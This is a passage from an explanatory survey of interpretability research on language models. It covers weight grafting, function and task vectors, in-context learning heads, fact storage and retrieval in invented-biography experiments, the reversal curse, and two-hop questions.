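An earlier way to locate a skill was to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then searched for a small set of weights to graft. Grafting copies the fine-tuned values of those weights into the original model and leaves every other weight unchanged.

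Grafting about 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 numbers, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on each task when training data was plentiful. In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the sets of grafted weights for different tasks hardly overlapped.

This tests sufficiency, which the five mathematics heads lack, but only with the rest of the original model in place. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, the model lost the skill even if they kept 90% of the weights. The graft therefore contains what fine-tuning added, and most of what the task requires was already in the model. The result also depends on the training method. After training on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, they found a small graft that worked only if they penalised changes to the weights.

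Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, gave the same texts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of it specialised in mathematics. For each subject and language, they selected the 1% of channels (the individual numbers in a component's output) that differed most between the two models.

They describe the channels for different abilities as largely separate, but this is truer of languages than of subjects. Mathematics and science shared 68% of their channels in English and 81% in Arabic, while English and Arabic mathematics shared only 25%.

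Jin and colleagues then tried to restore the science skills that the mathematics model had lost in nine languages. Copying the weights for the selected channels, about 5% of all weights, raised its average score from 12.3% to 16.0%. Copying a larger share, about 11%, and then fine-tuning the model briefly gave 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for fine-tuning alone. But the general model scored only 25.5%, about what guessing would give on these four-option questions. Some of the recovery may be a better ability to answer in the expected form.

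### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into parts by design. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers disagree about whether individual experts specialize in subjects such as mathematics or code.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues against specialisation, describing a "standing committee" of experts that does not depend on the subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialise, but in narrow operations such as handling legal citations. Specialisation also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured whether experts favoured Hebrew or English text, and found a preference in 56% of a Qwen model's experts but only about a quarter of a Nemotron model's.

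*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results by looking at neurons inside the experts. In six models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output and selected the top 6.25% for each domain, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains.

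Most experts contain neurons for several domains, so an expert as a whole may have no clear subject. For a typical domain, though, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone, and the router tended to send those experts more of that domain's text. The top neurons also depended on the format of the task, with multiple-choice and open-ended versions of similar material sharing only 35% of them on average.

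A skill may not depend on a neuron even if the neuron contributes a lot to it. Pruning experiments provide better evidence of dependence. When Zhou and colleagues kept half the expert neurons in a Qwen3 model, choosing them for their importance across eleven domains, the model scored 4.0% on the coding benchmark MBPP. When they chose the same number using only the five domains that involve writing open-ended answers, it scored 66.8%, but its multiple-choice performance fell to 80% of the original model's.

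## Picking up a task from a few examples

A competent model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" answers "slow", although the prompt contains neither a description of the task nor the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model works out a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. If the examples were pairs of English and French words, the same model would translate "fast" into French. The model has both skills, so something in its computation has to select the right one.

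### Induction heads

An early candidate for the mechanism was the induction head, which also appears in the name circuit. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and predicts that token again. If a text has already mentioned "Mary Smith", an induction head at a later "Mary" raises the logit of "Smith". The induction head depends on a previous token head in a lower layer, which records at the position of "Smith" that the token before it was "Mary". The induction head then attends to positions whose record matches the current token.

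As Yin and Steinhardt recount in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), the early evidence came from Olsson and colleagues (2022), who studied models with one to three layers and no MLPs. When induction heads formed during training, the models became better at using context, and removing the heads made them worse at it. They measured this by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

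But copying alone can't produce "slow". At the last colon, an induction head would attend to the words that followed the earlier colons, "cold" and "small", and raise their logits. This might indicate that the answer is an adjective, but some other component has to identify the task.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task itself. They first averaged GPT-J's state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to the state for a new word, with no examples in the prompt. At layer 12, this made the model produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To find a stronger signal, they searched for the attention heads that carry it:

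1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The model now gives the right answer less often.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over all the tasks, and choose the heads with the largest averages. Todd and colleagues chose 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B.
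5. For each task, add up the chosen heads' average outputs from step 1.

The result is the task's function vector:

function vector for task t = sum over the chosen heads of (head's average output on task t)

The heads are the same for every task, but their outputs differ, so each task has its own vector. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the example prompts. Todd and colleagues tested a vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model's layers.

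The main test covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. It included only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples, so a score of 100% would mean the vector fully replaces the examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
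| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

With no examples in the prompt, the vectors also reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B on 34 further tasks. The scores with shuffled examples are less impressive, because those prompts still show what kind of word the answer should be.

The same antonym vector makes the model answer "slow" to one word and "dry" to another. The vector can't hold the antonym of every word, so most of the answers must come from the model's weights. This is good evidence that a function vector retrieves a stored skill.

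### What the vector carries

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, GPT-J gave the antonym in 52.7% of cases with the vector. The French vector sometimes affected more than the word being translated. For example, after translating "link", GPT-J continued the whole sentence in French.

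The antonym vector does not simply shift a word's representation to that of its opposite. If adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", adding v to "cold" would give "hot" + 2v rather than "hot". Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, which suggests that intermediate layers have to carry out the skill after the vector is added.

Some vectors, however, contain a lot of information about the answers. When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the vector for capital cities, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". They then built a new vector to match only the top 100 tokens. It scored 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original. The same procedure reduced the score on antonyms from 48.2% to 4.8%. So a list of likely answers accounts for much of the capital vector's effect but hardly any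 of the antonym vector's.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether vectors for simple tasks add up to a vector for a more complex one. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", for example, one task is to copy the first country and another is to name its capital. They built a vector for naming the last country's capital as follows:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

They compared these sums in GPT-J with vectors extracted directly from examples of the complex task. Here they counted all queries, including those that the model got wrong with examples. These are five of the eight tasks:

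| Task, applied to the last item in a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The sum performed better than the extracted vector on seven of the eight tasks, and better than a prompt with ten examples on three. GPT-J seems able to combine the choice of an item with an operation on it, but most of these sums don't work well enough to replace examples.

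### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) describe the method in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. It uses prompts such as "small → big, fast →". From a prompt with examples, it takes the whole state at the last arrow, at one layer. This state, called the task vector, then replaces the state at the arrow in a prompt without examples.

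Todd and colleagues add selected heads' outputs to the existing state, whereas this method overwrites it. Overwriting can erase errors from earlier layers, but it also brings in whatever else the state from the old prompt contained. To limit this, the old prompt ends with a different query, so the task vector can't contain the answer to the new query.

### Which heads matter more

Induction heads might be the same heads that make up function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction by running each model on 50 random tokens repeated twice and measuring how much each head attended to the token that an induction head should copy. For function vectors, they used the patching score of Todd and colleagues.

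The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Still, heads that scored high on one measure were usually around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

Yin and Steinhardt then removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They tested the models with ten examples per task, on 19 tasks they had not used to choose the function vector heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. When they removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed. Removing function vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

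The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on answers and chose induction heads only for where they attend. But the result need not contradict the early evidence, which measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though less clearly in the largest. Predicting later tokens better and following a few examples are different abilities, though researchers have used the same name for both.

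The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads first had high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this, but they did not try it.

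### Recognising the labels and learning the mapping

Suppose the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The model has to recognise that the answer should be one of these two words, and work out which one fits a new review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and look for separate attention heads behind each in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

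Every label has its own vector in the unembedding matrix, and together these vectors span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this subspace. The learning score measures whether this part favours the right label:

learning score = output · (right label − wrong label) / recognition score

With more than two labels, the numerator is an average over the wrong labels. Suppose there are just two labels, with vectors (1, 0) for the right one and (0, 1) for the wrong one. A head with the output (3, 3) raises both logits equally, so it has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of 0. A head with the output (1, 0) has a recognition score of 1 and a learning score of 1.

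Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of heads by each score from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while the learning heads attended more to the query.

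The experiment does not quite separate recognising a known task from learning a new one, as these names suggest. A model that can already judge sentiment may use that skill to choose between "positive" and "negative", in which case its "learning" heads would have learned nothing from the prompt. A harder test replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", so the model could infer their meanings only from the examples. Removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy, which is better evidence that they help with new mappings. Removing the recognition heads now did little harm, so those heads may depend on familiar labels.

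Yang, Cho and Inoue, unlike Yin and Steinhardt, found that removing induction heads greatly hurt performance, mainly because the models stopped giving valid labels. They also removed induction heads that had high recognition scores, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of task matters too, because the right label in a classification task usually appears among the examples and can be copied, while the answer to an antonym question usually doesn't appear there.

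### Training a vector instead of extracting one

A function vector may do badly because the model does not represent the task in one place, or because the extraction method missed part of it. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, removed the second possibility by training the vector directly. They kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find the vector θ that minimised

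−log p(right answer | query, θ),

where the prompt contained no examples. They tested the learned vectors in Llama 3.1 8B on seven tasks, including antonyms, capitals and sentiment:

| Where the vector goes | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last token of a prompt with eight examples | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

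Eight examples alone gave slightly under 80%, so a single learned vector can do at least as well. But learning a vector is a small amount of fine-tuning. As with other steering vectors, its success suggests that the weights already hold most of the skill. It doesn't suggest that the model forms such a vector when it reads examples.

Learned vectors also carry over poorly to other tasks. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained one on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. With this vector, the model scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar dataset with the labels "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the five other tasks. Since guessing between two labels would give about 50%, the vector may have made the model answer "true" or "false" without helping it choose.

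Another experiment, on film reviews, supports the same conclusion. A vector constructed to raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative", without favoring either, did about as well as the learned vector at most layers. Apparently, Llama 3.1 8B could already tell good reviews from bad ones, and the vector mainly had to specify which words to use as answers. Selecting a stored skill may therefore require very little information when the main thing missing is the output format.

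### The same task from different heads

The patching procedure needs shuffled prompts and a separate run for each head. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a cheaper one, which needs only one run per prompt. They first use a large body of text to estimate what each head typically adds at a given token, such as a colon. They then subtract this from the head's average output at the final colon of the example prompts:

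deviation = average output on the task's prompts − expected output at a colon

They choose the ten heads with the largest deviations and add those deviations together. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared both ways of choosing heads, and combined each with both ways of building the vector. These are the accuracies on prompts without examples:

| Task | Heads by patching, outputs | Heads by patching, deviations | Heads by deviation, outputs | Heads by deviation, deviations |
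|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Language of a country | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither method is reliably better, and choosing heads by deviation failed completely on capitals and currencies. The two methods had only two or three of their ten heads in common, yet both produced good vectors for antonyms and past tenses. So, at least in this model, a task can have several working function vectors built from mostly different heads, much as it can have several circuits. In GPT-J, the two methods had more heads in common and gave similar accuracies.

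In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector for capitals made the model name a capital city on all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. When Adler and colleagues decoded the vector, capitals that had not appeared in the examples also ranked high, so the vector represented the category rather than a memorised list. A vector can therefore specify the kind of answer without enabling the model to retrieve the correct one.

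### Where one vector is not enough

Antonyms and capitals are tasks that come up many times in a model's training, but with a made-up numerical function, the model has to work out the coefficients from the examples. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, studied small transformers trained to continue lists of inputs and outputs from random functions, such as f(x) = w · x with a new w in each prompt. They used prompts longer than any in training, on which the models' in-context learning breaks down, and found that function vectors could not restore it.

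Saglam and colleagues then gave every head its own trained weight and built a separate vector for each layer:

vector for layer l = sum over the layer's heads of (trained weight × head's average output)

They report that this works for both numerical and language tasks. Vectors can therefore represent these functions, though the unweighted sum of a few heads at one layer cannot.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found task vectors in similar small models, but the vectors were often weak. On linear functions, a three-layer model had an average squared error of about 0.25 with a task vector, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but it did somewhat better with the examples themselves. In deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread over several layers, so no single state captured it well. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards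 the model for answering from a single vector could strengthen the vectors. Training can therefore encourage a model to form one vector per task, but in-context learning does not always produce one.

A single vector can also fail on language tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word ("not"), and the other was to find the words it applies to ("call customer service often"). They used only sentences that the models handled correctly when given ten examples. For the negation word, the best vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For the words it applies to, accuracy was between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the type of vector and the answer format.

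The success on negation words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only possible answers were "not", "no" and "n't", and a vector that simply favoured "not" could score well. The failure on the other task is more informative. The need to produce several words may not fully explain it, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the task was to give only the last word. Task vectors generally did better here than function vectors, perhaps because they overwrite the old state. With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B copied out the affected words correctly 76.0% of the time. The examples remain available to every layer and at every new token, so the model may use them repeatedly, which one added vector cannot reproduce.

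## Invented biographies whose facts are stored but cannot be retrieved

A function vector can call up a skill only because the weights already hold it in a usable form. Weights can also hold facts in a form that the model can't use to answer questions. This is hard to show with an ordinary language model, because nobody knows everything in its training data. If it correctly answers a question about where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question with its answer.

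Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each person has a six-sentence biography that gives their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work in a fixed order. Only the first sentence contains the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on the other half, whose biographies had been in the training data but who had not appeared in any of the questions.

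### One biography or five

A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, trained on one biography per person, learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy as it read a biography. Full fine-tuning taught it nearly all the answers for the first half of the people. For the other half, accuracy averaged 9.7%, and more than half of that came from birth dates, which always follow the name directly. A model with 682 million parameters that read each biography 1,350 times did no better.

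Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the biographies:

| Biographies in training | Accuracy on people without training questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings, in the fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The facts are the same in every row, so the low scores don't come from missing information. Rewording works because it stops the model from relying on one sequence of words.

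Mixing the questions into the original training also helped, raising accuracy to 86.6% with one biography per person. But questions made up four-fifths of the training entries, far more than a normal model would see. The model first learned the facts about half of the people from their questions, and only later connected those facts with the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test.

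### Where the fact is attached

To see what rewording changes inside the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on its last layer at six positions in each biography, just before each attribute. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the words that introduce the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to everything that came before it, as if it had learned that someone with this birthday and this university works at Meta. A question that contains only the name leaves out those other details.

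With five shuffled rewordings, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the first position, before the biography had stated any of them. A second kind of probe used only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across datasets. So rewording attaches the attributes to the name, which is also where the enrichment step of factual recall gathers them.

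A probe's failure is weak evidence by itself. But fine-tuning failed on the same facts, and these probes were more flexible than usual because they could also make small changes to the token vectors.

A model can learn to retrieve facts about people whose biographies it has seen in only one wording, if it also trains on reworded biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five shuffled rewordings of each biography, and fine-tuned only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Varied text about some people apparently teaches the model to attach facts to names in general. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text has to resemble the biographies.

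### Using a fact without writing it down

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started from the model trained on five shuffled rewordings of each biography, which could give nearly everyone's birth month and major. They fine-tuned it on questions that require one more step, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. They also gave each of the 100 majors an invented "luckiness" from 0 to 99 and asked whose major was luckier.

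In one version the model had to answer at once. In the other it could first write the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music". These are the results after fine-tuning on 50,000 people:

| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
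| By how much? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models cannot do these tasks efficiently without writing the facts first. The model did learn to tell even months from odd ones, but it needed tens of thousands of examples to learn a rule about 12 months, and reached only 75.9% accuracy with 10,000. When ranking majors, a model did barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples.

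Training the model to write out the facts did little to improve the answers it gave immediately. Fine-tuning it beforehand on plain questions about the same facts did not help much either. A likely reason is that the model retrieves the fact too late in the forward pass to work on it, whereas every layer can use a month that the model has already written out.

The limit applies only to facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 was born earlier, it was right only 52.3% of the time, although it could recall 99% of the birth dates in their sample. Its accuracy was 71.1% for celebrities born between 1900 and 1950. The tests date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

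Part of a fact can be harder to retrieve than the whole. Some models gave Anya's full birth date correctly but failed when asked only for the year, which comes last in an American date.

### The reversal curse

All the questions so far start from the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li also asked for the name, given the attributes. Accuracy was near zero, even when the question listed every attribute and asked only for a first name. Rewording the questions didn't help, nor did mixing such questions into the original training. Accuracy improved only when the training biographies put some attributes before the name.

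Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure in models trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others with the description first, with 30 rewordings of each that kept the order. When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7%. When the question reversed that order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time. Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one, so there was no sign that it had partly learned the reversed facts.

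Berglund and colleagues added other facts to the training data in both orders, hoping the model would learn to reverse facts generally, but it did not. A model can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic.

The reversal curse would make sense if training attaches the attribute to the name. A question about who directed a film starts from the film, and training would not have attached Daphne Barrington's name to it. Berglund and colleagues also found a gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4's training data is unknown and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

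The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. Because this training supplies the missing order, the improvement doesn't show that a model can work out the reverse for itself.

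### Two bits per parameter

A model might fail to answer because it has no room for the facts. To measure how much a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) again used invented people in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*. They chose each attribute at random from a known list, so they knew how much information the biographies contained. For example, a birth city chosen from a list of 200 contains log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits.

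They estimated what a model had learned from its loss on the names and attributes only, ignoring the rest of the text:

bits learned = N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses on names and attributes are p₁ and p₂, and e^p is roughly the number of options the model has not ruled out. If the model gives the right birth city, out of 200, a probability of one half, e^p is 2 and the city counts as log₂(200/2) = 6.6 bits. Dividing the total number of bits by the number of parameters gives the capacity ratio.

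Across GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, this ratio peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, as long as training presented each fact 1,000 times. Model depth and width made little difference.

By this measure, one person's attributes come to 47.6 bits. With 100,000 people, the names add 10.6 bits each, for a total of about 5.8 million bits, which would fit in 2.9 million parameters. The model that answered only 9.7% of questions had about 30 times as many parameters, even without counting the vectors for tokens that never occur in the biographies, so lack of capacity can't explain its failure.

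The ratio also doesn't measure whether a model can retrieve what it stores. Models trained on one biography per person still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but fine-tuning could extract almost none of that information. Models trained on varied biographies could retrieve most of the facts they stored.

Several things lower the ratio:

- With 100 presentations of each fact instead of 1,000, it falls to about 1.
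- Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each has almost no effect, but rounding them to 4 bits lowers it to 0.7.
- Splitting each MLP layer into 32 experts lowers it by a factor of 1.3, even though the model then uses only 8.8% of its parameters for each token.
- If seven-eighths of the training text is junk, the ratio for the useful facts falls by a factor of 20 at 100 presentations. A special token at the start of every useful text reduces the loss to a factor of 2.

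At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the attributes of about 290 million invented people. The capacity would drop to 7 billion bits with 100 presentations per fact, or to about 4.9 billion bits with 4-bit weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words, so their claim holds only if a word carries less than 0.7 bits of knowledge on average. They give little support for this assumption. Also, 7 billion parameters is well beyond the sizes they tested.

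Removing every MLP layer hardly changed the ratio at 1,000 presentations, but lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100. Attention layers can therefore store facts in a model without MLP layers, but this doesn't show that they store most of the facts in a model that has both.

### How frequent tasks crowd out rare ones

The cost of junk suggests that what a model learns about one thing depends on what else it is learning. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this for tasks instead of facts. Their theory covers a simple model with room for N features, trained on a mixture of regression tasks. The best such model keeps the N features with the highest utility:

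utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters to it

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5% (invented figures), and the importance of each task's features falls in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A model with room for four features uses all four for the common task, however long it trains. It learns the rare task's first feature only if it has room for five.

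Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two made-up tasks into this text. Each example consisted of two tokens from a list of 100 and an answer. One task was to compare the tokens' places in a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one every ten batches. They reserved half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing.

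Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models could. This held on the reserved examples too, so the larger models had learned the tasks instead of memorising answers. On modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was fairly frequent.

When Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in each batch, the model learned the comparison task less well, even though the total number of examples was the same. In the simple model, this happened because a small version learned some of the rare task at each insertion and then lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote it. A larger version kept enough to build on at the next insertion.

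To look for the same interference in the language models, they measured how much updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that the comparison task needed. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap), the figure was 0.10 ± 0.09 for the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The first figure is noisy, and both cover only selected neurons in the first MLP layer. The results are consistent with interference causing the small model's failure but don't establish that it did.

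According to the theory, a common task stops interfering once the model has learned it, because its errors no longer produce large updates. This may also explain why Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk data did no harm when it repeated the same 1,000 people, but great harm when it described 100 million people whom the model never had time to learn.

### From invented people to real models

New facts are useful only if the model already has a way to retrieve them. Feng and colleagues (2024) use the term "extractive structures" for what pretraining must supply to make this possible. In one of their examples, a model that learns "John lives in Tokyo" should be able to say what language people speak where John lives, which also requires it to combine facts. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for the simpler case of retrieving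 a stored fact. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the relations and phrasings through which pretraining stored the facts, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact. If it covers too few, the facts can remain inaccessible. The proof is for a single layer, so it may not apply to larger models.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) reports the best test on real models. Mehri and Schütze took 70 relations that models have already learned, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned eleven models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, on the new words for some places and then tested them on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, but only if it can use the stored fact that both cities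 are in Europe.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze had measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's state at the place's name. Within each model, the probe's performance predicted success on the new relation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the names occurred in training text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

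When a model gave the wrong word, the researchers translated it back into the answer it stood for, so "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". These errors matched the probe's top answers more often than the model's own, which suggests that the fine-tuned models used the information the probe could read.

This result comes from much larger models and supports the central finding from the biographies, since a fact that a model can state may still be useless for learning something new. But Mehri and Schütze did not change how readable the facts were, so some other property of the relations could explain both the readability and the success. They also trained each model until it answered every training example correctly, and gentler fine-tuning might give different results.

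## Two-hop questions, which need two stored facts in one pass

A model that can state each of two facts may still fail on a question that needs both. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it has to retrieve that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and that his mother was Lula Mae Hardaway. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The answer to the first hop, which is also the subject of the second, is called the bridge entity. Here it is Stevie Wonder, whose name does not appear in the prompt.

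A model that can write out its reasoning can name Stevie Wonder first and then answer an ordinary question about his mother. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in one pass through the layers.

### The depth bottleneck

In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, the pass might go like this:

1. In layers 1 to 10, at the last token of "Superstition", MLP layers add facts about the song, including its singer. This is the usual first step in recalling a fact about a named subject.
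2. In layers 11 to 16, attention heads copy information about Stevie Wonder to the last position.
3. In layers 17 to 32, the model looks up his mother and raises the logit of "Lula".

If the prompt is "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", his name is available from the first layer, so the model can retrieve a fact about him stored in layer 5. In the two-hop question, the model doesn't identify him until after layer 5, so it can retrieve the fact only if a higher layer also stores it.

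The "Superstition" example comes from a 2024 study by Sohee Yang and others. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the study found that language models identify the bridge entity on such prompts, with weaker evidence for the second hop.

### Where each hop happens

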